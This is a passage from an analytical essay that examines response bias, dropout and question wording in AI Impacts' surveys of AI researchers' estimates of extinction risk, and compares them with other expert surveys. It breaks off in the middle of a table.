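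$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q\,k\,a}{(1-q)\,a} = k\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where $p$ is the published share. A share divided by the rest is called the odds, so the observed odds are $k$ times the true odds. The published 38% corresponds to odds of 0.61. If $k$ is 1.5, the true odds are 0.41 and the true share is about 29%.

The table applies this to the 2023 figure. Its middle columns show what each value of $k$ would mean in practice, given that 15% answered overall.

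| $k$ | Concerned researchers who answered | Unconcerned researchers who answered | True share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 12% | 18% | 48% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 38% |
| 1.25 | 17% | 14% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| 3 | 34% | 11% | 17% |

A value below 1 means that worried researchers are less likely to answer than others, in which case the survey understates concern.

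The value of $k$ depends on where the line between concerned and unconcerned is drawn. AI Impacts' main claim, that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, uses a lower line. On the long-run impact question, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5%. If researchers who give at least 5% were 1.37 times as likely to answer as the rest, their true share would be exactly half, and any larger $k$ would push the median below 5%. The response rates would then be about 17% for the first group and 13% for the rest. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace asks whether "massive bias" could have produced the survey's results and finds it unlikely. But a moderate bias would be enough to undo the main claim on this question, so the evidence has to rule out moderate bias too.

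### The critics' case

Critics argue that $k$ is probably well above 1. A researcher who worries about AI catastrophe has more reason to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey about the future of AI than one who thinks such talk is silly. AI Impacts is known for its interest in AI risk, and earlier waves made headlines, so some recipients can guess what the questions will be about. Some critics add that the results don't match what they hear from colleagues, but those colleagues aren't a random sample either.

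Grace accepts part of the argument and thinks that people who work on reducing existential risk from AI probably do respond more often. Many of them know the survey and like it, and a handful wrote to AI Impacts to check that it had invited their safety-minded colleagues.

Grace also knows of a few people who didn't take part because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 of the nearly 20,000 people invited used it. Two of the 12 said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. Grace takes this as a hint that objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, although she doubts the figure is that high.

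Even if 10% of nonrespondents refused on principle, the result would not change much. In 2023, they would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them were unconcerned and everyone else was like the respondents, the true share would be about 35% instead of 38%. But twelve people are too few to establish the 10% figure. Grace also points out that "don't have time" may conceal an opinion, because a more worried researcher might have found the time.

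Selection by opinion does not always inflate reported concern. An invitation to a survey on AI progress could appeal just as much to people excited about the technology, who may give low estimates of the risk.

### The invitation and the names on it

AI Impacts tries to keep people's views from affecting whether they respond. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. If most recipients decided based on that phrase, their opinions about extinction could have affected their decision only indirectly.

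The invitation did contain clues, since it gave some of the organizers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. Grace doubts that the links mattered, because the abstract of the 2016 paper covers only timelines and AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey doesn't mention extinction until well into the text. But recipients who already knew the survey didn't need to follow a link. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that the attention paid to earlier waves has made it "increasingly likely" that recipients recognize the survey. The vague wording therefore makes a very large $k$ improbable only among people who had never heard of it.

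In 2023, 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages before they had to give an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. If they all left because they were unconcerned and found the questions absurd, counting them would lower the 2023 share from 38% to 32%. The real effect must be much smaller, because many of them probably never reached the third page and people abandon online forms for many reasons.

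In 2022 Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitation, using combinations of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (an Oxford institute that studied existential risk), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, known for its warnings about advanced AI), AI Impacts, and no name. Each combination of logos got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no pattern she could make sense of. Oxford alone did especially well, for example, and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute did especially badly.

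Grace says this was not a careful experiment. She sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. With 200 invitations per version, a response rate of 8.5% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so only a large effect would have stood out. The trials make it unlikely that any of these names greatly increased the number of respondents. But even with larger batches, response rates would not show whether a MIRI logo attracted worried researchers and put off as many skeptical ones, which would shift the answers. To find out whether the names affected the results, AI Impacts would have to compare the risk answers of people who saw different logos.

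Grace gives two more arguments that recognition of AI Impacts doesn't explain the results. First, hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts in 2016, but the response rate was higher than in 2023 and the median for "extremely bad" was the same 5%. Second, recognition should be stronger among people who studied in the United States than among those who studied in Asia, yet the median on the extinction questions was higher in the Asian group. Both are evidence against the idea that the median reaches 5% only because fans of AI Impacts answer, but they are weaker evidence about the share of worried respondents. The mean on the long-run impact question fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023 while the median stayed at 5%, so a change in who answered could also leave the median unchanged.

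### Payment and reminders

Payment gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their views. In 2023 AI Impacts tested how payment affected response rates, using two random groups of about 1,000 addresses each. It offered one group $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. The response rate was substantially higher in the paid group, so AI Impacts then offered the reward to everyone, including the group initially offered nothing. Half of respondents finished the survey in an estimated 16 minutes or less.

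If many people answer for the $50, their opinions should have less effect on who answers, and $k$ should move closer to 1. Payment can introduce a different imbalance, since $50 means more to a student than to a well-paid engineer, but that would bias the risk answers only if students and engineers disagree about risk. The published response rates don't show whether the paid and unpaid groups gave different answers, which would be more useful to know. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect.

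AI Impacts also announced the 2023 survey in advance, discussed concerns with researchers who wrote back, and sent at least four reminders. In the 2022 trials, the first emails brought in 8% to 9% of recipients and repeated reminders raised the rate to about 17%, so roughly half of the 2022 respondents answered only after a reminder. If worried researchers are the keenest to take part, those who answered the first email should be more worried than those who answered the fourth reminder. AI Impacts could check this from its records of when each answer arrived. Little or no difference would suggest, though not prove, that people who never answered are similarly worried.

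### Respondents compared with the people who didn't answer

In 2023 AI Impacts looked up public information about random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups by gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer.

| Group | How often they answered | How their opinions differed | Effect on published concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Same medians as academics | No clear direction |
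| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | Expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad | Slightly too high |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely as the average invitee | 59.0% gave "extremely bad" at least 5%, against 57.8% of everyone | Practically none |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely as the average invitee | Higher median on the extinction questions among those who studied there | Slightly too low |

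These imbalances are too small to distort the results much. Women made up about one in ten of both samples. Suppose they were 12% of the people invited but 8% of respondents, and were ten points less likely than men to put the risk at 10% or more. The published share of respondents giving that answer would then be 0.4 points too high. The gender gap in response is uncertain, since the difference between 8% and 12% is only about two standard errors in samples this small.

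Critics suspect that the published figure is too high, but differences in response rates by region would make it too low. People who had studied in Asia made up 39% of the respondents whose region is known. If they answered at 84% of the average rate, their true share was about 46%. If they were also ten percentage points more likely to put the risk at 10% or more, the published figure would be 0.7 points too low. This calculation follows the FAQ in applying the 84% to people who did their undergraduate studies in Asia. The paper says only "people in Asia", which may mean people who live there now.

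The comparison covers only traits that an outsider can look up, which don't include a non-respondent's views on extinction. Two men of the same age at the same university may hold opposite views on AI risk, and if the worried one is more likely to answer, the comparison won't show it. It can therefore rule out a large bias from gender, region, career stage or employer, but not a bias within those groups.

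The comparison helps show which values of $k$ are realistic. Working in industry affects how much time people have, how much $50 matters to them, and perhaps whether their employer approves of surveys. Yet academics were only about 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely to answer as people in industry, depending on how many of those invited worked in industry. An opinion that the invitation doesn't mention would probably have a weaker effect, so a $k$ of 1.2 or even 1.5 is plausible, but 3 would be surprising. If the factor is at most 1.5 in either direction, the true 2023 share is between 29% and 48%. This range is a judgment, not a statistical margin of error, and it is much wider than the two points either way expected from chance.

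### People with a special interest, and people with none

Few respondents in 2023 reported a special interest in the topic, which suggests that activists did not flood the survey. AI Impacts asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey illustrated with "This has been a particular interest of mine". For the timing of HLMI, 7.6% chose the same answer.

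Grace treats the 10.3% as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community, which also limits how much that community could have distorted the results. Suppose this whole group gave "extremely bad" a probability of 10% or more, and that they were three times as likely to respond as other researchers. They would then make up just under 4% of the people invited. Weighting them to match would lower the share of respondents who gave 10% or more from 38% to about 33%. Some people with a special interest surely gave low answers, so the real effect must be smaller.

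The 10.3% figure doesn't put the same limit on selection among everyone else. A researcher who occasionally reads about AI risk and finds it somewhat troubling would have answered "a moderate amount". If such people are slightly more likely to respond than colleagues who find the subject dull, $k$ is above 1 even with no activists in the sample. Many slightly more willing respondents could have a larger total effect than a few enthusiasts.

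Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about these impacts gave the same 5% median on the direct extinction questions as the whole sample. The subject had come up in their conversations a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it. They are also less likely to know who AI Impacts is.

However, the median can stay the same while the share of people giving high estimates changes. The median could be 5% both in a group where 35% of people put the risk at 10% or more and in one where 47% do. The result therefore supports the claim about the median much better than it supports the figures of 38% to 51%. It also covers only people who answered. Among researchers who have hardly thought about the subject, those who feel vaguely uneasy could still be somewhat more willing to take part than those who don't, although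 it is hard to see why that tendency would be strong.

### Leaving midway

People who start the survey but do not finish it are a separate problem, because the response rate counts them as respondents. In 2022, 536 of 738 respondents (73%) finished, and in 2023, 2,650 of 2,778 (95%) did. "Finished" appears to mean that a person saw the last question, whether or not they answered all the others.

In the 2023 survey, an average of 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question, about when machines could fully replace AI researchers, got answers from 90%. Everyone who saw the long-run impact question answered it, probably because it was the only one they couldn't skip.

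In 2022, AI Impacts assigned the general extinction question to only a random fraction of respondents. The 149 people who answered it were 3.5% of the 4,271 invited, and some critics have cited figures like this against the survey. But that percentage overstates how many people declined to answer, because it counts those who were never assigned the question. The relevant nonresponse comes from people who never began the survey and those who left before they reached the question.

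For 2023, Grace considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% of people who left early were the least concerned, and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. Her conclusion about the median is right, but in the same scenario the share of respondents giving at least 10% on the general question would fall from 47% to about 42%.

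People who left the survey before finishing could have biased the results far more in 2022 than in 2023. If those who left in 2022 were 20 points less concerned than those who finished, a figure based on the finishers alone would be about five points too high for the whole group. In 2023, the same difference would have made the figure one point too high. There is no sign that people left in 2022 because of the risk questions, but their opinions are unknown. The difference in completion matters for the reported fall in concern, which a later section tests.

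Grace also uses the low dropout rate as evidence about the people who never began the survey. If many researchers declined because they expected questions about extinction, she argues, more of those who began should have left when they reached such questions. The argument has some merit, but people who have started a survey and expect $50 for it have a reason to put up with questions they dislike. It also works only for 2023, since more than a quarter of those who began the 2022 survey dropped out.

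### A steady bias and a changing one

For trends, the size of $k$ matters less than whether it stays the same. Write $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the true odds in two waves and $O_1$ and $O_2$ for the observed odds. Then

$$\frac{O_2}{O_1}=\frac{k_2}{k_1}\times\frac{T_2}{T_1}$$

If $k$ is the same in both waves, it cancels out of the ratio and almost cancels out of the difference between the two shares. For example, if the true share rises from 30% to 35% and $k$ is 1.5 both times, the survey would report a rise from 39% to 45%. Both levels are nine or ten points too high, but the reported rise of between five and six points is close to the true rise of five.

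Suppose instead that the true share stays at 30% while $k$ rises from 1 to 1.5. The reported share would rise from 30% to 39%, although nobody had changed their mind. Even an increase in $k$ from 1.2 to 1.4 would add about 3.5 percentage points.

A falling response rate can create a false trend if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. When the rate drops from 15% to 10%, a third of the usual respondents have stopped answering. If they were 15 points less concerned than those who remained, the published share of concerned researchers would rise by five points. The drop matters much less if the gap between respondents and non-respondents stays the same. If respondents are ten points more concerned at both rates, the bias grows from 8.5 points to 9, so the drop adds only half a point of bias.

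Publicity could have changed $k$ after 2022. Before ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, few researchers would have connected an email about the future of AI progress with extinction. Afterwards many more could have, and some would have read about the survey itself. Worried researchers might then have become keener to respond, and critics such as Dietterich, who declined after reading the questions, might have become less willing to, both of which would raise $k$.

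But publicity could equally have lowered $k$. Once AI risk was in the news, researchers with no strong feelings about it may have become interested enough to answer, and skeptics may have answered to correct the headlines. The 2023 invitation list was also larger and reached many people who had not been invited before. The direction and size of any change in $k$ are unknown.

Grace describes the comparison of respondents with non-respondents only for 2023, so it can't show a change over time. Repeating it in every wave would show whether different kinds of researchers had started to answer, but not whether their opinions had more influence on whether they answered. To test for that, AI Impacts could use Grace's idea of a much larger payment and offer it to a random group in each wave. The difference between that group's answers and everyone else's would give some indication of the bias, and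 a change in that difference would be a sign that the trend was partly a change in who answered.

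## Surveys by other teams placed on the same line

Other teams have also asked AI researchers about catastrophe, sometimes in the years between ESPAI waves, but adding their results to the same graph can mislead. For example, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 2% for "extremely bad" long-run effects of HLMI, based on 2019 data. The ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, so on a combined graph researchers' concern would seem to fall and then recover.

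### The 2% of 2019

Two members of the 2019 team had worked on the first ESPAI wave, and they kept much of it.

| | ESPAI 2016 | Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | ESPAI 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | 2015 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 2018 authors at the same conferences, plus everyone who answered in 2016 | Half of the 2021 authors at the same conferences |
| Definition of HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | New invitees: machines do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. 2016 respondents: the old definition | As in 2016 |
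| Answer format | 100% split among five outcomes | Same | Same |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% or 20% | 17% |
| Answers to this question | about 350 | 373 | 559 |
| "Extremely bad": median | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad": mean | 9% | 7% | 14% |

The 2019 response rate is 20% in Zhang and colleagues' paper and 17% in a companion paper, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which apparently counts the people recontacted from 2016 among those invited. Both figures are close to the rates of the neighboring waves.

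AI Impacts' warning that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with its own applies more to the timing questions than to this one. Zhang and colleagues print the question and say they used the same one as in 2016. The medians were calculated directly from respondents' answers, without curve fitting, so the method of analysis can't explain the difference either. The questionnaire also covered AI governance and immigration, which may have put respondents in a different frame of mind, but the main change in wording was the definition of HLMI.

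A machine that beats the median worker at 90% of tasks is less powerful than one that beats human workers at everything. A researcher who thinks the danger grows with capability should therefore give a lower risk estimate under the 2019 definition, even if they are as worried as before.

Zhang and colleagues' data allow a partial test, because the people recontacted from 2016 saw the old definition. The team summarized each person's five probabilities in a score from −2 (certainly extremely bad) to 2 (certainly extremely good):

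$$S = 2p_{\text{extremely good}} + p_{\text{good}} - p_{\text{bad}} - 2p_{\text{extremely bad}}$$

The average score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.63 in 2019 among people who saw the new definition. The 68 people who answered in both years averaged 0.48 the first time and 0.47 the second. All of the extra optimism therefore came from respondents who were new to the survey and also saw a new definition, and the data don't separate those two causes.

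The recontacted group is small, with a margin of about 0.18 either way, so its result rules out a large change of mind but not a modest one. The means that AI Impacts published for 2022 give a score of 0.29, which is 0.23 lower than in 2016. The recontacted researchers had not become that much more pessimistic by 2019, so the drop either happened after 2019 or came from surveying new people.

Chance could also have produced much of the dip. Suppose 52% of researchers in 2019 would have given "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. In more than one in five random samples of 373 people, fewer than half would do so, and the median would fall to around 2% because few people answer 3% or 4%. Chance could also explain the rise in the score between 2016 and 2019. For all respondents together, the rise had a p-value of 0.08, so chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about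 once in twelve comparisons.

The 2019 dip also stands out only in the medians. The means for 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023 were 9%, 7%, 14% and 9%, so on a graph of means 2022 would stand out instead. The 2% median for 2019 is no evidence that concern fell and recovered, and it is best left out of the ESPAI series.

Surveys can sometimes be compared even when their wording differs. Zhang and colleagues also asked about narrower milestones, such as an AI writing a bestselling novel. The 2016 question was when a milestone would be feasible, whereas the 2019 question was when somebody would achieve it and make it public, which should come later. Yet 13 of the 18 forecasts moved earlier, the one for the novel from 2059 to 2034. The new wording should have made the dates later, so it cannot be why they moved earlier. The same argument can't rule out wording as the cause of the change in answers about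 "extremely bad" outcomes, because the new definition pushed those answers down and they did go down.

### Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, just before and during the second ESPAI wave. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed or weakly agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions by AI systems could lead to a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

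In the same summer, 48% of ESPAI respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%. This comparison doesn't show that language researchers were less worried than other AI researchers, because "plausible" has no fixed probability. One person might call a 1% risk plausible, while another might use the word only for something they half expect.

The surveys also cover different events. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus could reject the statement because the AI would not have made the decision. Some respondents objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and the use. Others thought nuclear war was much too extreme a comparison and said they would have agreed to something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many respondents are seriously concerned about harm from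 AI.

The percentage also leaves out people who called the question ill-posed, felt they knew too little to answer, or preferred not to. They made up less than 20% of respondents on every question, so between 29% and 36% of all respondents agreed. The scale had no neutral option, and respondents were told to pick a side if they leaned even slightly.

Michael and colleagues recruited openly through mailing lists, conference flyers and social media, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. The published results cover the 327 respondents with at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years, about 5% of all such authors. That 5% can't be compared with the ESPAI's response rate, because nobody knows how many authors saw the invitation. Americans were overrepresented, at 58% of respondents compared with 35% of members of the field's main association.

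The results of agreement questions depend heavily on which statements the survey team writes. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both. It is reasonable to hold both views, but a journalist could cite the first result to show that experts are worried and the second to show that many think the worry has gone too far.

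### Naming one's greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted each of the 3,718 answers into up to three categories. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the answers, which the abstract rounds to 3%.

The question asks researchers for only one worry, which helps explain why this result looks irreconcilable with the ESPAI results. Malicious use was the most common answer at only 10.6%, but the other 89% may care about it too. Only 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

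Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The data don't support that conclusion, because the team never asked whether researchers were concerned about an existential threat. The paper's statement that 3% "prioritise" existential risks is much closer to what the survey question measures.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk. One answer under "disempowerment" was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what the ESPAI's direct extinction questions describe. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of answers. The share of answers expressing this kind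 of worry is somewhere between 3.4% and 12%, since an answer about "advanced AI" may not be about catastrophe.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv. They sent two reminders and did not pay participants. Of those invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 completed it (5.3%), and the analysis covers 4,260 (4.3%). O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%, against 15% for the 2023 ESPAI. Both 7.6% and 4% are correct for what they count, but the fairest comparison is between people who finished, which gives 5.3% for this survey and about 14% for the 2023 ESPAI.

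They in turn criticize the ESPAI for treating researchers as forecasters and leaving no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They have a point about priorities, since a researcher who enters 10% on the ESPAI form may hardly ever think about extinction, and an open question can reveal that. An open question also avoids Dietterich's objection that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea, but it doesn't show how likely people think an outcome is.

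### Probability, agreement and mention

A researcher might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% in one survey and agree in another that a catastrophe is plausible. When O'Donovan and colleagues ask for her greatest worry, she might write "misinformation" because she already sees it affecting elections. Her answers are consistent, but she would count as worried about catastrophe only in the first two surveys.

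Suppose, for simplicity, that all three surveys were about the same event. Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ gives it. The surveys then count people who meet different conditions:

$$\text{probability of at least 10\%:}\quad p_i \ge 0.10$$

$$\text{agreement:}\quad p_i \ge \tau_i$$

$$\text{mention:}\quad w_i > v_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the probability at which that person starts to call something plausible, $w_i$ is how much the event worries them, and $v_i$ is how much their greatest other worry does. Converting any of the three shares into another requires knowing each person's threshold and other worries. The order can reverse, because someone who puts the risk at 2% may name it as their greatest worry when so much is at stake, while a colleague who puts it at 10% may not call it plausible.

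The three measures can also change independently over time. If scandals made researchers more worried about privacy, fewer of them would name existential risk, even if nobody's estimate of it had changed. Similarly, agreement would rise if public debate made them more willing to call unlikely events plausible, even if their estimates stayed the same.

### A million deaths within five years

Numerical probabilities can be just as hard to compare when they refer to different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025, in which panelists answered anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and could revise their ratings. The panel rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. It gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organizations and governments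 took no further measures against them. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the figure was 21.5%.

These results are not evidence of a sharp rise from the ESPAI medians of 5% and 10%, because "catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005. An expert could consistently give a 20% chance to a loss of that size within five years and a 1% chance to human extinction at any time. The Delphi event is less severe than the ESPAI one but has a much shorter deadline, so neither includes the other, and either could be more probable.

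The Delphi figures are also means, and in the 2023 ESPAI the mean answer to the general extinction question was more than three times the median. Comparing a Delphi mean with an ESPAI median would therefore produce a large gap even if both groups had given identical answers.

The 24 figures also can't be added up to give one overall risk, because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The chance of at least one catastrophe must be at least 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities alone. If the risks were independent, with 18 at 10% and the other six at 5%, that chance would be 89%. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarize what experts believe, that the thresholds for different harms may not be equally severe, and that small changes to them could push a risk above or below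 10%.

Their paper also includes a figure from a forecasting tournament, whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure is a probability, whereas the similar-looking 3% in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of worries is a share of people.

### Which rows can be compared

| Survey and fieldwork | Population | Outcome | Horizon | Format | Result |
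|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, September 2019 to March 2020 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | "Extremely bad", given HLMI (weaker definition for most) | None | Probability | Median 2% |
| Michael and colleagues, May to June 2022 | Authors of at least two recent NLP papers | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war, through AI decisions | This century | Agreement that it is plausible | 36% agree |
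| ESPAI, June to August 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | "Extremely bad", given HLMI | None | Probability | Median 5%, with 48% at 10% or more |
| O’Donovan and colleagues, June to July 2024 | Authors of AI preprints | Whatever the respondent names | None | Greatest worry, in own words | 3.4% name existential risk |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | Authors at six AI venues | Extinction or comparable disempowerment | None | Probability | Median 10% |
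| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Panel of 272 experts | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, for each of 24 risks | Five years | Probability, over three rounds | Mean of at least 10% for 18 risks |

No two rows of this table form a trend. Even the two ESPAI rows report answers to different questions. The closest pair is the 2019 survey and the 2022 ESPAI, which used the same question with different definitions.

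Publication order can add to the confusion. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025) first reported O'Donovan and colleagues' data, and their paper followed a year later. An article from 2026 could easily present the 3% as newer than the ESPAI answers of December 2024, although it comes from answers given about five months earlier.

Comparisons within a row are much safer, because the question stays the same. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate the risks again, assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic measures, and the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five. In Michael and colleagues' survey, 46% of women agreed with the statement about catastrophe, compared with 36% of all respondents. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable named existential risk or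 alignment as a worry, compared with 1% of those who don't.

Surveys that ask different questions can still be evidence about the same broad claim. If hardly any AI researchers took catastrophe seriously, it would be surprising to find 36% agreeing in one survey and 48% giving a probability of 10% or more in another, with different recruitment and wording. Together, the two results are better evidence against that claim than either is alone. O'Donovan and colleagues' result is evidence against a different claim, that extinction is what AI researchers worry about most, and it fits Grace's impression that they often worry more about other things.

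AI Impacts could connect the three measures by using them all with the same respondents. It could ask for their greatest worry on the first page, before anything in the questionnaire suggests an answer, and add the statement about nuclear war after the extinction questions. The answers would show how many researchers who put the risk at 10% or more name it unprompted, and what probability most researchers have in mind when they call a catastrophe plausible.

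## Testing two reported changes of mind

People who cite a difference between two ESPAI waves as a change of mind rely on an argument that they rarely spell out:

1. The difference is too large to be due to chance.
2. The question measured the same thing in both waves.
3. AI Impacts invited similar groups of researchers both times.
4. The people who answered represented those groups equally well both times.

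Therefore, researchers changed their opinions.

The premises only need to be roughly true. A one-point bias hardly matters when the difference is ten points, but it matters a lot when the difference is four or five. If a premise fails, the published difference isn't good evidence that researchers changed their minds, though they may have done so, and possibly by more than that difference.

### The fall from 2022 to 2023

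On the long-run impact question, 48% of 559 respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10%, compared with 38% of 2,704 respondents in 2023. The standard error of the difference is 2.3 percentage points, so the fall is about 4.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 30,000 comparisons. The mean probability fell from 14% to 9%, which is also well beyond what chance would explain.

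The other four outcomes in the question show where the probability went. These are the mean answers that AI Impacts gives for the first two waves and AI Impacts for the third:

| Long-run impact of HLMI | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% |

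The mean for "extremely bad" fell five percentage points between 2022 and 2023, while the means for the three moderate outcomes rose by seven in total (the columns don't add up exactly because of rounding). The 2023 mean for "extremely bad" was the same as in 2016, but the other answers did not all return to their 2016 levels. Respondents in 2023 gave 27% to the two bad outcomes together, compared with 23% in 2016 and 31% in 2022.

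Answers also moved towards the middle on a question about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. The share of respondents who called this "among the most important problems in the field" fell from 21% to 13%, but the share who thought it was not a real problem or not an important one also fell, from 18% to 14%. If researchers had simply become less worried, or if fewer worried researchers had answered, the share of dismissive answers should have risen, though the four-point drop could be due to chance.

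The question may not have measured the same thing in both years, even though its wording was the same. AI Impacts described the two questionnaires as "mostly identical" when it announced the 2023 results, but it had changed the order and flow of the survey. About half of the respondents in 2023 saw the new block about everyday risks, such as misinformation, before anything about extinction.

Thinking about misinformation first could plausibly lead someone to move probability from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". But for this to explain the whole fall, people who saw the block would have had to be at about 28% if those who didn't had stayed at 48%. AI Impacts chose at random who saw the block, so a difference that large would be easy to find in the public 2023 data.

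The question also seems to have moved within the survey. In 2023 it was apparently on the third page, which was the first page to mention extinction, and almost everybody who started the survey answered it. In 2022 about a quarter of respondents didn't, which suggests that it came later that year. If respondents in 2022 had already answered questions about superintelligence, they may have been thinking more about extreme outcomes. That is a guess, and unlike the effect of the everyday risks, it can't be tested with the existing data, because everyone in a given wave probably saw the question in about the same place.

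**Could dropout explain it?** Grace and colleagues say that all participants received the long-run impact question, but 179 of the 738 respondents in 2022 didn't answer it. Most of them probably left early, since 202 people didn't finish the survey. A few may never have seen the question, because AI Impacts gave repeat participants the same questions as before instead of a new random selection.

If all 179 left early and the true share in 2022 was already 38%, then 280 of the 738 would have answered 10% or more. Of the 559 who answered, 268 did so, which leaves 12 of the 179, or about 7%. People who left would have had to be about one-seventh as likely to give such an answer as people who stayed. People who left before reaching the question can't have been reacting to it, so such a large difference is hard to believe.

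A smaller difference is quite possible. If the people who left were ten points less concerned than those who stayed, dropout would explain about two points of the fall. In 2022, 663 people gave a usable date for HLMI or FAOL, 104 more than answered the long-run impact question, so at least 104 of the 179 who left had given a forecast. Anyone with the public 2022 data could check whether those people expected the technology later than the people who stayed.

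**Were the invited groups alike?** The four venues added in 2023 could explain the whole fall only if their authors were half as likely as NeurIPS and ICML authors to put the risk at 10% or more. That is unlikely, because the two groups gave such similar timelines. One year of turnover at the two original conferences is an even weaker explanation. Newcomers to the field tended to be slightly more worried than people with long experience, so an influx of them would have raised the figure.

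The easiest premise to doubt is that respondents represented the surveyed researchers equally well in both years. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to answer in 2022 and equally likely in 2023 ($k$ falling from 1.5 to 1), the published share would have dropped from 48% to 38% without any change of opinion. That would mean 21% of concerned and 14% of unconcerned researchers answered in 2022, and 15% of both groups in 2023.

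Payment is one possible reason for such a change. AI Impacts offered everyone $50 in 2023, and its page on the 2022 survey doesn't mention payment. If it paid nothing in 2022, or much less, people would have needed more interest in the subject to respond that year. The share of respondents who finished rose from 73% to 95%, which would fit this explanation.

If researchers had become less worried, or if fewer of the worried ones had answered, the answers to the direct extinction questions should also have fallen. But the medians stayed at 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about loss of control.

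A median can stay the same even when many answers change. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general question. A fall as large as the one on the long-run impact question would put the 2022 share at about 57%. If the true share were 57%, a random sample of 149 people would have a median as low as 5% only about 4% of the time. The loss-of-control median is less informative because it could have been 10% in 2022 whether 51% or 61% of respondents gave at least 10%.

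So answers to the general question probably did not fall as much, which suggests the cause was specific to the long-run impact question, such as its new position or the everyday risks that preceded it. This evidence is not strong because it rests on 149 people. The means would be a better test. Grace and colleagues show the 2022 means for the direct questions only in a chart, but the answers are public. If the mean for the general question had also fallen by five points, that would be about 2.5 standard errors, so it should be visible.

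No single alternative explains the whole fall comfortably, with the possible exception of a change in $k$. But they don't have to work alone:

| Source of the fall | Modest assumption | Effect on the share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
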